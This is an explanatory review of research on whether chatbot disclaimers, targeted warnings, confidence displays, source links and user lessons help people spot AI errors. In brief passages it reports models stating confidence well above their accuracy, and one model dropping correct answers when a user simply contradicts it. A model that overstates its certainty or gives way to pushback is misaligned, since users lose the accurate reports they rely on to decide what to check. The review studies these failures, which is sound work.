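### How repetition weakens a warning

People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues described how this happens with computer security warnings in a 2016 paper called *From Warning to Wallpaper*. In 2018 Vance's team published two longer experiments. In one, they recorded people's brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week, and found that attention to the warnings declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In the other,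 phone users saw permission warnings whenever they installed apps, and heeded the warnings less and less over three weeks. In both experiments, the decline was smaller for warnings that kept changing their appearance.

ChatGPT's notice probably loses its effect faster than a permission warning does, because it doesn't interrupt people or make them press a button. This is a guess based on how people respond to permission warnings, which are a different kind of warning. Blanchard and colleagues say that field studies of how people deal with errors from an organisation's AI assistant are rare.

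Ignoring a general notice is also partly reasonable. In the earlier example of 100 questions at work, the model got five answers wrong, so a notice beside every answer would be a false alarm 95 times out of 100. A warning beside only the 20 citations would accompany a real error about one time in five. If a better model cut the citation error rate to 2%, that warning too would be a false alarm 49 times out of 50.

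### Doubting, checking and relying

A warning can change what users think without changing what they do, so it matters what an experiment measures. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three responses. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means comparing it with another source, though this can fail to reveal an error. Reliance means letting the answer affect a decision. The woman might doubt the 30 days but not look them up, or look them up on a page about a different kind of product. She might also reject the answer without checking it.

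General warnings are mostly meant to make users sceptical. A review by Blanchard and colleagues found that they had the "weakest and most mixed effects" of the measures organisations could easily adopt, but only three of the 18 studies it covered tested a general warning. Few of the studies measured doubt directly, so when a warning failed, it is usually unclear whether people never doubted the answer or doubted it and used it anyway.

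*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that planted false information in a chatbot's answers. The participants who relied on the chatbot most sometimes hesitated and asked it follow-up questions, but they still adopted its answers.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that some users trust chatbots by default and rarely verify answers even with a search engine available, while others stay sceptical whatever the chatbot does. A general notice adds little for the sceptics, and the trusting users are probably the least likely to read it. The paper also found that how hard people thought a question was for the chatbot predicted how much they relied on it. If that belief affects their behaviour, telling users which questions are hard for a model should do more than reminding them that it makes mistakes.

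### ChatGPT's notice and 186 medical students

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) report the most direct test of the wording of ChatGPT's warning in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students read an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT, and could then switch. Only one of the two groups saw ChatGPT's usual notice displayed prominently.

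Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the notice and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (1 means no effect), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. This is consistent with anything from the notice cutting the share of changed diagnoses from 15.3% to about 8% to raising it to about 32%. A trial would need about 680 independent decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 15% to 10%. This one had about 280 per group, and they were not fully independent because each student made three. The notice may have had no effect, but the trial could easily have missed a reduction of a third, which would be enough to justify adding one line of text.

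The students also trusted ChatGPT very little to begin with. On a scale where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it completely, they scored 0.15, compared with an average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that trust was already so low that the notice could hardly reduce it further. Someone who normally does what ChatGPT suggests might react differently to the notice.

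*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading AI explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy among 111 less experienced medical students, while correct explanations didn't significantly help.

The trial is also limited because Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to fit both diagnoses. Students who ignored ChatGPT weren't necessarily avoiding a mistake, so the trial measured how much people take advice rather than how well they reject bad advice. The notice may have made students think, however. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those warned explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those not warned, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.059).

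### A disclaimer that helped on one task

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether people could tell good advice from bad. They recruited 400 people online and asked them to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate by eye the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was correct half the time. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

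On the logic questions, people who had first disagreed with the advice then followed it this often:

| | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed wrong advice as readily as correct advice. The disclaimer improved the ratio significantly (p = 0.04), but Bo and colleagues found no such improvement from two more elaborate designs, one of which highlighted uncertain words. People who saw the disclaimer also gained less confidence from following wrong advice than from following correct advice. This is the best result for a general notice in the three studies, and it is evidence that such notices can work.

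The evidence for this result is also weak. The experiment tested three designs on two tasks, and even if none of them had any effect, six independent tests would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one result below p = 0.05. The share of correct final answers also didn't differ significantly between the groups.

On the jars, the disclaimer produced no significant improvement in the ratio. It seemed to make people more cautious about all advice. They adopted the model's number almost exactly in 39% of the cases where it would have improved their estimate, down from 47%, and in 21% of the cases where it wouldn't have, down from 32%. Only the second fall was statistically significant, but if both are real, the value of the disclaimer depends on how often the model is wrong:

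| Bad estimates per 100 | Fewer bad estimates adopted | Fewer good estimates adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 7.2 |

An experiment that makes half of the advice wrong can make a general warning look more useful than it would be with current chatbots, which are wrong much less often on everyday questions. General caution is worthwhile when a model is wrong half the time, but if it were wrong a tenth of the time, people would give up more than six good estimates for each bad one they avoided. That might still be worthwhile if the bad estimate were a medicine dose, but for most questions it wouldn't be.

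The disclaimer also told participants to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to use outside sources, so they could only think again. Chatbot users can check other sources, so the same disclaimer might work better for them. But the participants saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect its effect to fade with long use. They think disclaimers may work best for new users and in short interactions, or when shown only where errors are especially likely.

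### Less trust, much the same influence

A longer explanation can lower people's trust in AI without protecting them much from a particular falsehood. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) showed this in two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Participants read a misleading article that ChatGPT had written in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with statements about it and their trust in AI-generated information.

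In the first experiment, showing some people ChatGPT's real notice after the article had no significant effect on either rating. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI can repeat human biases and make false statements. They trusted AI less than did people who read only the article, but the article influenced both groups about equally.

The second experiment was a harder test of teaching because the article now contained invented experts and statistics, including a professor whose research supposedly showed a 30% rise in innovation. The passage before it was longer, at 301 words, and warned readers that AI tools invent this sort of evidence. Trust fell again, but the article's influence didn't fall significantly. A 77-word correction after the article did reduce its influence, by telling readers that fact-checkers had found the evidence largely incorrect. The article had no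 measurable effect on people who got both the passage and the correction.

In the second experiment, the passage had a nearly significant effect (p = 0.071) that did not differ significantly from the correction's, so the contrast between them is weaker than it looks. Also, the ratings measured agreement with economic opinions, so a reader could dismiss the invented professor and still think that lower taxes help everyone.

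Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers of the passage became suspicious but didn't know enough economics to see which arguments were wrong. This is a serious problem for a lesson that only describes how models fail, because a user who has learned that chatbots invent evidence also needs to know how to look up the professor. The correction avoided this problem by identifying the false material, but a developer that could identify false material in a chatbot's answer should fix the answer instead.

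Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning makes people surer about when to use a chatbot. In an experiment on health questions with 500 people, they compared a standard disclaimer with a series of cards about the risks. Each card stayed on screen for at least five seconds and included a question about whether the reader already knew the information. Some versions described health risks specifically, and some explained why models make errors.

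The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and the health versions lowered it further. Overall, they didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Participants who scored better on two questions about AI reported more confidence after the cards than after the standard disclaimer. Those who scored worse lost more trust but were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

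But more confidence isn't always an improvement. Among people who saw only the standard disclaimer, those who understood chatbots less were more confident about when to rely on them, and some of that confidence was probably misplaced. Zhou and colleagues also measured attitudes, not whether anyone checked an answer. Their results support making warnings specific to a subject, but don't show whether the health cards would stop a patient from following bad advice.

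### Does admitting mistakes make a chatbot seem honest?

Some critics fear that disclaimers backfire, because a chatbot that admits its limits may seem honest and therefore more believable. This is plausible, since advertisers have long admitted small flaws to make the rest of a message more credible.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) offers thin evidence that disclaimers can make an AI seem honest and so raise users' confidence in it. In its survey, 52 people rated short passages of advice about finance, medicine and AI that had a disclaimer in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top, or no disclaimer. Placement had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. The claim about honesty rests on written comments, such as one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations.

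The survey's main measure is also doubtful. When a passage had no disclaimer, people still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 for the banner. Many of them were evidently not rating the effect of a warning they had seen.

Better tests haven't found the effect. ChatGPT's notice didn't significantly change trust in the experiment by Spearing and colleagues, although their data only weakly favoured no effect over a small one. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, cite a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations left users' trust unchanged. And the detailed cards used by Zhou and colleagues lowered trust, when a longer list of admitted faults should have raised it if candour were so persuasive. (Those cards came from researchers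 and not from the chatbot, so they are a less direct test.)

Even if a disclaimer leaves average trust in a chatbot unchanged, some people could trust it more after reading the disclaimer and others less. The participant in Todkar's survey may well have described a real reaction. But nothing so far suggests that this reaction is common enough to make a notice worse than no notice, so it is a weak reason for developers not to tell users about errors.

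### Warnings beside particular answers

Targeted warnings should avoid some of these problems, since they appear less often. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing such warnings in daily life in *Safety Nudges*. They built a browser extension that sends each chatbot answer to a second AI model, normally from a different company. This model checks for 14 kinds of problem, including overconfidence and possible hallucinations. If it finds one, a small label appears under the answer, and the user can click it for an explanation and see the suspicious passage highlighted.

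Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried the extension for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, and one realised that "chatbots may be inaccurate more often than I had previously thought." But this awareness didn't necessarily lead to a discernible change in behaviour. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest change. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people would still read the labels after several months, given that the extension puts one under every answer it checks, even when it has found nothing wrong.

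The awareness may have been partly mistaken, because the second model can also be wrong. A user who sees many false alarms will come to believe that chatbots are less accurate than they are.

Warnings can be even more specific when their writer knows exactly what is wrong. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings about chatbots that try to change people's political views. A general version explained that developers or others can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate. A specific version also named the question at issue and the side the AI was instructed to argue for. The researchers could write the specific version because they had given the AI those instructions. A developer rarely knows in advance that a particular return period is false, so it has to base its warnings on an estimate of the risk.

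Such estimates will miss some errors, and users may take the absence of a warning as a sign that an answer is safe. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2020 study of news headlines with more than 5,000 participants. When some false headlines carried a warning, people judged the unmarked headlines more accurate than when there were no warnings.

Whether targeted warnings help a chatbot user depends on how many errors they cover and how carefully she checked answers before. Suppose she used to catch half of the wrong answers by checking now and then. If she now checks only the answers with a warning, and the warnings cover 60% of the errors, she misses 40 out of 100 errors instead of 50. If they cover 30%, she misses 70. A developer that adds targeted warnings should therefore measure how many errors have no warning and tell users that an answer without a warning can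 still be wrong.

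## Whether confidence displays and sources help users spot errors

A developer can show users an estimate of how reliable each answer is, instead of attaching warnings to some answers. Such a confidence display helps the woman with the headphones only if it shows lower confidence in "30 days" when that answer is wrong than when it is right, and only if she then checks. Links to sources don't show how reliable an answer is, but they can make checking easier.

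### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and choosing among the likelier ones. If "30" gets a probability of 90% and "14" gets 8%, a developer can use the 90% as a confidence figure. But that figure measures how likely the model is to write "30", which isn't quite the same as how likely the claim is to be true. A model that has the right policy may split its probability between "30 days" and "a month" and so look unsure.

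*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies that sell access to their models often don't release these probabilities. If the headphone shop built its assistant on such a model, only the developer could display the probabilities.

Anyone can ask a model how sure it is, but the number it gives is generated text, like the rest of its answer. That number may partly reflect how the tester worded the request, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge about their own results.

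Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This is a longer version of the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used, and it too misses errors that the model repeats. It also takes several times as much computing.

### Calibration is not enough

To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bands by stated confidence and compare each band's confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

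$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_b - \text{stated confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. The formula uses only the size of each gap, so the result doesn't show that the model was overconfident in the first band and underconfident in the second. The result also depends on the choice of bands. If a tester put all 100 answers in one band, the average confidence would be 78% and the share correct would be 71%, so the error would fall to 7 points without any change in the model.

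A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a user spot errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. In the earlier example of 100 questions at work, where 5% of answers were wrong, a chatbot could print "95% sure" under every answer and have no calibration error. Like a general notice, this would not show the user which answers to check. If the chatbot printed 99% beside the common questions and 79% beside the citations, it would be just as well calibrated, and the user would know to check the citations.

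Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found that confidence figures for factual questions mostly have an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of questions wrong. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers at an AUC of 0.71, and about 28% at 0.85. If the chatbot marked those answers as doubtful instead, users could still read them, but at an AUC of 0.71 about half of the correct answers would carry a warning.

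### Do current models know when they are wrong?

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they had written and kept private. They scored each model by the average squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so a lower score is better. This method avoids having to choose confidence bands. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103. Five models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it was one of the newest Google models in the test.

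Good calibration on one test may not carry over to another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), models read values from images of charts and tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 98% but got 84% right. GPT-5.6 Sol also stated 98% and got 97% right, while Claude Fable 5 stated 89% and got 97% right. The test was small (34 questions in three versions each), but it shows why a user shouldn't assume that "98% sure" means the same in Gemini as in ChatGPT. In a harder test, where models had to find answers in a folder of financial documents, Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

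A badly calibrated confidence figure can still contain some information. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, but more often than not it had assigned higher chances to the conjectures it went on to settle. A developer could correct such figures by testing the model on many questions and scaling its confidence down accordingly. This correction can't help if the figures are the same for right and wrong answers.

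Arguing with a chatbot is also an unreliable way to test its confidence. *Certainty robustness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state higher confidence when it was right, but was extremely susceptible to a user who simply contradicted it. If a chatbot changes its answer after a user objects, that may be because of the objection and not because the answer was wrong.

### What people think models know

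Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge an answer's reliability from its text alone. They showed 301 people in the United States questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Each person judged 40 answers. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. The team obtained the models' confidence from word probabilities.

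The last column of the table shows what happened when the wording of the answer matched the model's confidence:

| Measure | Model | Model's own confidence | Users, ordinary explanation | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| AUC (higher is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
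| | PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

When people read GPT-3.5's ordinary explanations, their estimates of its accuracy were off by 26 points on average, mostly because they were too high. People were also only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence figures separated the two fairly well. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject weren't significantly better at telling them apart.

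The study's design partly explains the overestimates. Steyvers and colleagues chose many questions on which the models were unsure, to get a spread of confidence levels. GPT-4o got 85% of a large sample of trivia questions right but only 63% of the selected ones, and participants couldn't have known that the set was unusually hard. This matters less for the AUC, which depends on how people rank the answers, not on how high their estimates are overall.

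A second experiment varied how sure the answers sounded and how long they were. People trusted answers that began "I am sure" the most, those that began "I am somewhat sure" less, and those that began "I am not sure" the least. They also trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and answers with no explanation the least, but the explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation. Developers who train models to write the long answers people prefer may therefore be making errors more convincing.

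Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed between a third and two thirds of the gap in AUC between users and models. But no participant used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording independently of the model's confidence and afterwards selected the cases in which the two happened to match. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results. With an average choice of cut-offs, the AUC for GPT-3.5 would have been 0.65 instead of 0.69, still higher than with ordinary explanations.

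Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and matched wording didn't make these more accurate. People could better tell which of the model's answers were doubtful but didn't know enough to replace them. A display that helps people see which answers to doubt is therefore useful mainly to those who can look things up.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

People respond strongly to doubt expressed in words. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), they relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on answers that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. Phrases that express moderate confidence are harder to use. People relied on answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time, a difference few developers would have guessed.

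Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how an AI's expressions of doubt affect people's decisions when they can check its answers. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resource they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

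| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

(For the group without AI, the first figure is how often they reached the same answer independently.) Only the group shown first-person hedges differed significantly from the group shown AI answers without hedges. These hedges also raised the share of people who searched the internet from 23% to 34%. But people without AI still did at least as well as any other group, because nearly all of them looked the answer up.

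The hedges helped even though the researchers had placed them at random, so that right and wrong answers were equally likely to carry one. In the first-person group, a hedge raised users' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, but if they hold, and if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, random hedging does more good than harm only when more than about 26% of answers are wrong. A chatbot that is usually right therefore has to put its hedges mostly on the wrong answers.

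### Highlighting doubtful facts

Colour can single out one number in a sentence, which a hedge at the beginning can't. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of colouring with people choosing cars for a delivery business. Participants used an AI search tool to judge which car in each pair had more cargo space for its length. For two of the three groups, the tool coloured measurements red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. One of these groups also saw the more probable measurements in green.

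All groups did well on the first two pairs, where the tool was mostly right. On the third, its first answer was often wrong. Only 26% of participants without colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those shown only red and 58% of those shown red and green. Many of those who saw a red number asked the tool again before deciding, while most people without colours decided after a single query.

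This is the largest improvement in any of these experiments, but the design made it easier to achieve. Spatharioti and colleagues had secretly given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the third pair, so asking again produced the right number. An ordinary chatbot may just repeat its error. They also set up the task so that wrong numbers would tend to have low probabilities, which a developer can't arrange. They had to use GPT-3, by then an old model, because OpenAI didn't release word probabilities for its successor. Bo and colleagues found no clear benefit from highlighting uncertain words.

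The choice of what to highlight may explain some of the difference. Spatharioti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which programmers benefited more from highlights on code that was likely to need editing than from highlights on code the model had given a low probability. Users want to know what they will probably need to change, and word probabilities are only a rough guide to that.

### Sources as an aid to checking

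A link to a source avoids the calibration problem because it lets users judge the claim for themselves. It also makes checking cheaper. If a link cuts the cost of a check from $15 to $3, and $500 is at stake, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 0.6%, instead of 3%. In the example of 100 questions, even the common ones, of which 1% are wrong, are now worth checking. Checking all 100 costs $300, less than half of the $700 that the best strategy cost without links.

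This assumes that people open the link and find the error. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a made-up chatbot called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. People agreed with the chatbot this often:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
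|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer agreed more with wrong answers than with correct ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both correct and wrong answers. Sources alone made them agree more with correct answers and less with wrong ones. But chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the realistic comparison is between explanations with and without sources. In that comparison, adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers by only about six points.

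Of the 308 participants, 189 didn't open a single source link, and several wrote that the presence of links made an answer more credible. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who chose to click may have been more careful to begin with. Even they usually ended up with the wrong answer, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

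Contradictions within an explanation also helped users spot errors. When asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting such inconsistencies for users, though a developer that can detect them automatically could have the model try again instead.

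### Why developers may not want to show doubt

First-person hedges worked best in the medical experiment, but they also made people less keen to use the AI system. People rated their desire to use it 3.25 out of 5 without hedges and 2.91 with first-person ones. Impersonal hedges didn't lower the score, but they didn't significantly improve accuracy either. A developer that chose its wording by user satisfaction would probably pick the version that protects users less. One participant thought the system "was very non-committal", an impression that would hurt a product whose competitors sound certain.

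Colours may reduce user satisfaction less. Spatharioti and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in satisfaction, though people rated the tool with red and green colours 3.7 out of 5 and the plain one 4.2. With only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop.

Yona and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, say that companies are often unwilling to give up correct answers to avoid errors. They think honest hedging avoids this tradeoff because the model can still give its best guess. They also wouldn't count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model hedged it appropriately. Hedging is better than false certainty, but this definition would let a company lower its hallucination rate without getting any more answers right. A user who is wrongly told that a deadline is "probably 30 days" away and doesn't check would still miss it.

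There are also good reasons for caution. A figure such as 87% looks like a measurement, so it can make errors more convincing if the model is no better calibrated than Gemini 3.1 Pro was on the charts. Coarse displays imply less precision and may also work better. In pilots, Spatharioti and colleagues found that schemes with more than two colours were less effective. The researchers who ran the medical experiment, most of whom worked at Microsoft, warned regulators against blanket requirements to express uncertainty until there was more research. That position is in Microsoft's interest, but their results support it, because a small change of wording determined whether the hedges had a significant effect.

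### A display as a form of teaching

A good display would show users when to check an answer without teaching them where the model tends to fail. Someone who sees "30 days" in red can check the shop's website without knowing why chatbots get return periods wrong. Users don't have to remember a display as they would a lesson, and the developer can update it whenever the model changes.

She might also learn from the display. If the red numbers were often prices and deadlines, she could start to doubt those even in a chatbot without colours. In the car experiment, people who saw colours were more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources, so the colours may have made them think about reliability in general. But these experiments each lasted a single session, and none tested whether people judged answers better after the display was removed.

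A confidence display can't mark errors the model is confident about. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and expect that only adding knowledge to the model will remove them. As with targeted warnings, the developer therefore has to tell users that unmarked claims can also be wrong. A sentence or two beside the display would be enough, without a course on how language models work.

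## Whether onboarding and training work

Unlike a warning or a coloured number, which users see while reading an answer, a lesson has to change what they do days or months later, when nothing on the screen reminds them of it. It should also make them selective about what they check. In the earlier example of 100 questions at work, a well-taught user would check the 20 citations and not the other 80 answers. A trial that shows only that people became warier of AI, or did better on a quiz, doesn't establish whether they would check selectively.

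Researchers have tested lessons ranging from a single sentence to a 20-hour course. The studies used different tasks and participants, so their results can't show how much each extra hour of teaching adds.

### One sentence about where a system fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had 225 people label 30 items each. Each person judged whether hotel reviews were truthful or deceptive, classified satellite images, or identified birds. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's suggestions, and a third saw the suggestions plus a sentence beside items of a kind the AI often got wrong, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The researchers simulated the AI so they could set its accuracy, which was about 95% on ordinary items but 40% and 20% on two difficult kinds of item.

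With one pair of woodpecker species, people who saw only the AI's suggestions did significantly worse than people without AI, and adding the sentence removed that disadvantage. The sentence made no significant difference in the other five difficult groups, but each condition had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed modest improvements. Blanchard and colleagues overstate the results when they cite this experiment as evidence of better error detection in all three tasks.

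In Cabrera and colleagues' study, some participants labeling hotel reviews read that the AI was right about only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. They did no better on these reviews than people who hadn't seen that figure. There were only two possible labels, so they could have been right about 80% of the time by doing the opposite of what the AI suggested. The researchers suspect that participants didn't know what to do with the information. An accuracy figure alone may therefore help users less than an instruction such as "confirm return periods on the shop's own page."

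Practice may help too. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the sentences got better at judging reviews, by about 0.6 percentage points per review. That is a reason to include a few practice questions in onboarding.

These sentences were closer to targeted warnings than to lessons, because they appeared beside the items they described. Someone who had read the sentence about woodpeckers a week earlier would have had to remember it and recognise that it applied.

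### A few minutes on health questions

Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, tested two explanations of which health questions are riskier to ask ChatGPT. A developer could easily show either to new users. One was an animation lasting 3 minutes 40 seconds, and the other was a set of seven images with the same content. Six members of the public helped make them. The trial analysed data from 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had no university education. A control group saw a poster about healthy eating.

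Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try). Lower-risk questions included "What is gout?", and higher-risk ones included whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for it.

| | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
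| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 4.13 | 3.70 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

Both lessons made people less willing to ask the riskier questions without making them less willing to ask the others, which a general notice can't be expected to do. The animation's effect was large, at about 0.7 standard deviations. The effect on higher-risk questions didn't differ significantly between people with limited and adequate health literacy, although only 103 participants had limited health literacy.

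However, the trial measured what participants intended to ask ChatGPT, not what they asked it the next time they were ill. They answered immediately after a lesson that had told them which kinds of question to avoid, so they could do well by repeating its advice. The animation group also had to stay on the page for the full 3 minutes 40 seconds, and the images group for only one minute, which may explain why the animation did better. Users of a real product could close either lesson, and Ayre and colleagues say it isn't clear how well the lessons would work outside a controlled setting.

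It is also uncertain whether following the advice would make people better off. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT about symptoms and calls a doctor has probably gained, but someone without a doctor to call may end up with no advice at all.

### Learning to use AI well

OpenAI's and Anthropic's courses teach people to get good work out of a model and to question it. An experiment with management consultants suggests that being good at getting work out of a model may not help people question it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes the 2023 experiment, in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of prompting. The overview used videos and documents to explain effective ways to use GPT-4.

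About half of the consultants developed ideas for a new shoe through 18 tasks that suited GPT-4. The others got a business case designed to lead GPT-4 to a wrong answer. They had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

| Group | Quality on the shoe tasks (1–10) | Correct on the business case | Time on the business case |
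|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.38 | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 5.68 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and overview | 5.86 | 60.0% | 26 minutes |

The overview slightly improved work on the shoe tasks, where GPT-4 was already useful. On the business case, consultants who had received it did worst. The gap of about 11 points between the two GPT-4 groups comes from a single case and is significant only at the 10% level, so it could be chance. But consultants with the overview were significantly faster than those with GPT-4 alone, which fits the idea that they had learned how to work efficiently with the model but not how to spot when its answers were wrong.

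Their mistakes would also have been hard for a manager to catch. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the reasoning of both GPT-4 groups as more coherent and persuasive than that of the consultants without AI, even when the recommendation was wrong.

The overview taught usage strategies, so this is a warning about prompting courses, not evidence against teaching users where models fail. A developer that offers only prompting courses could make overreliance worse.

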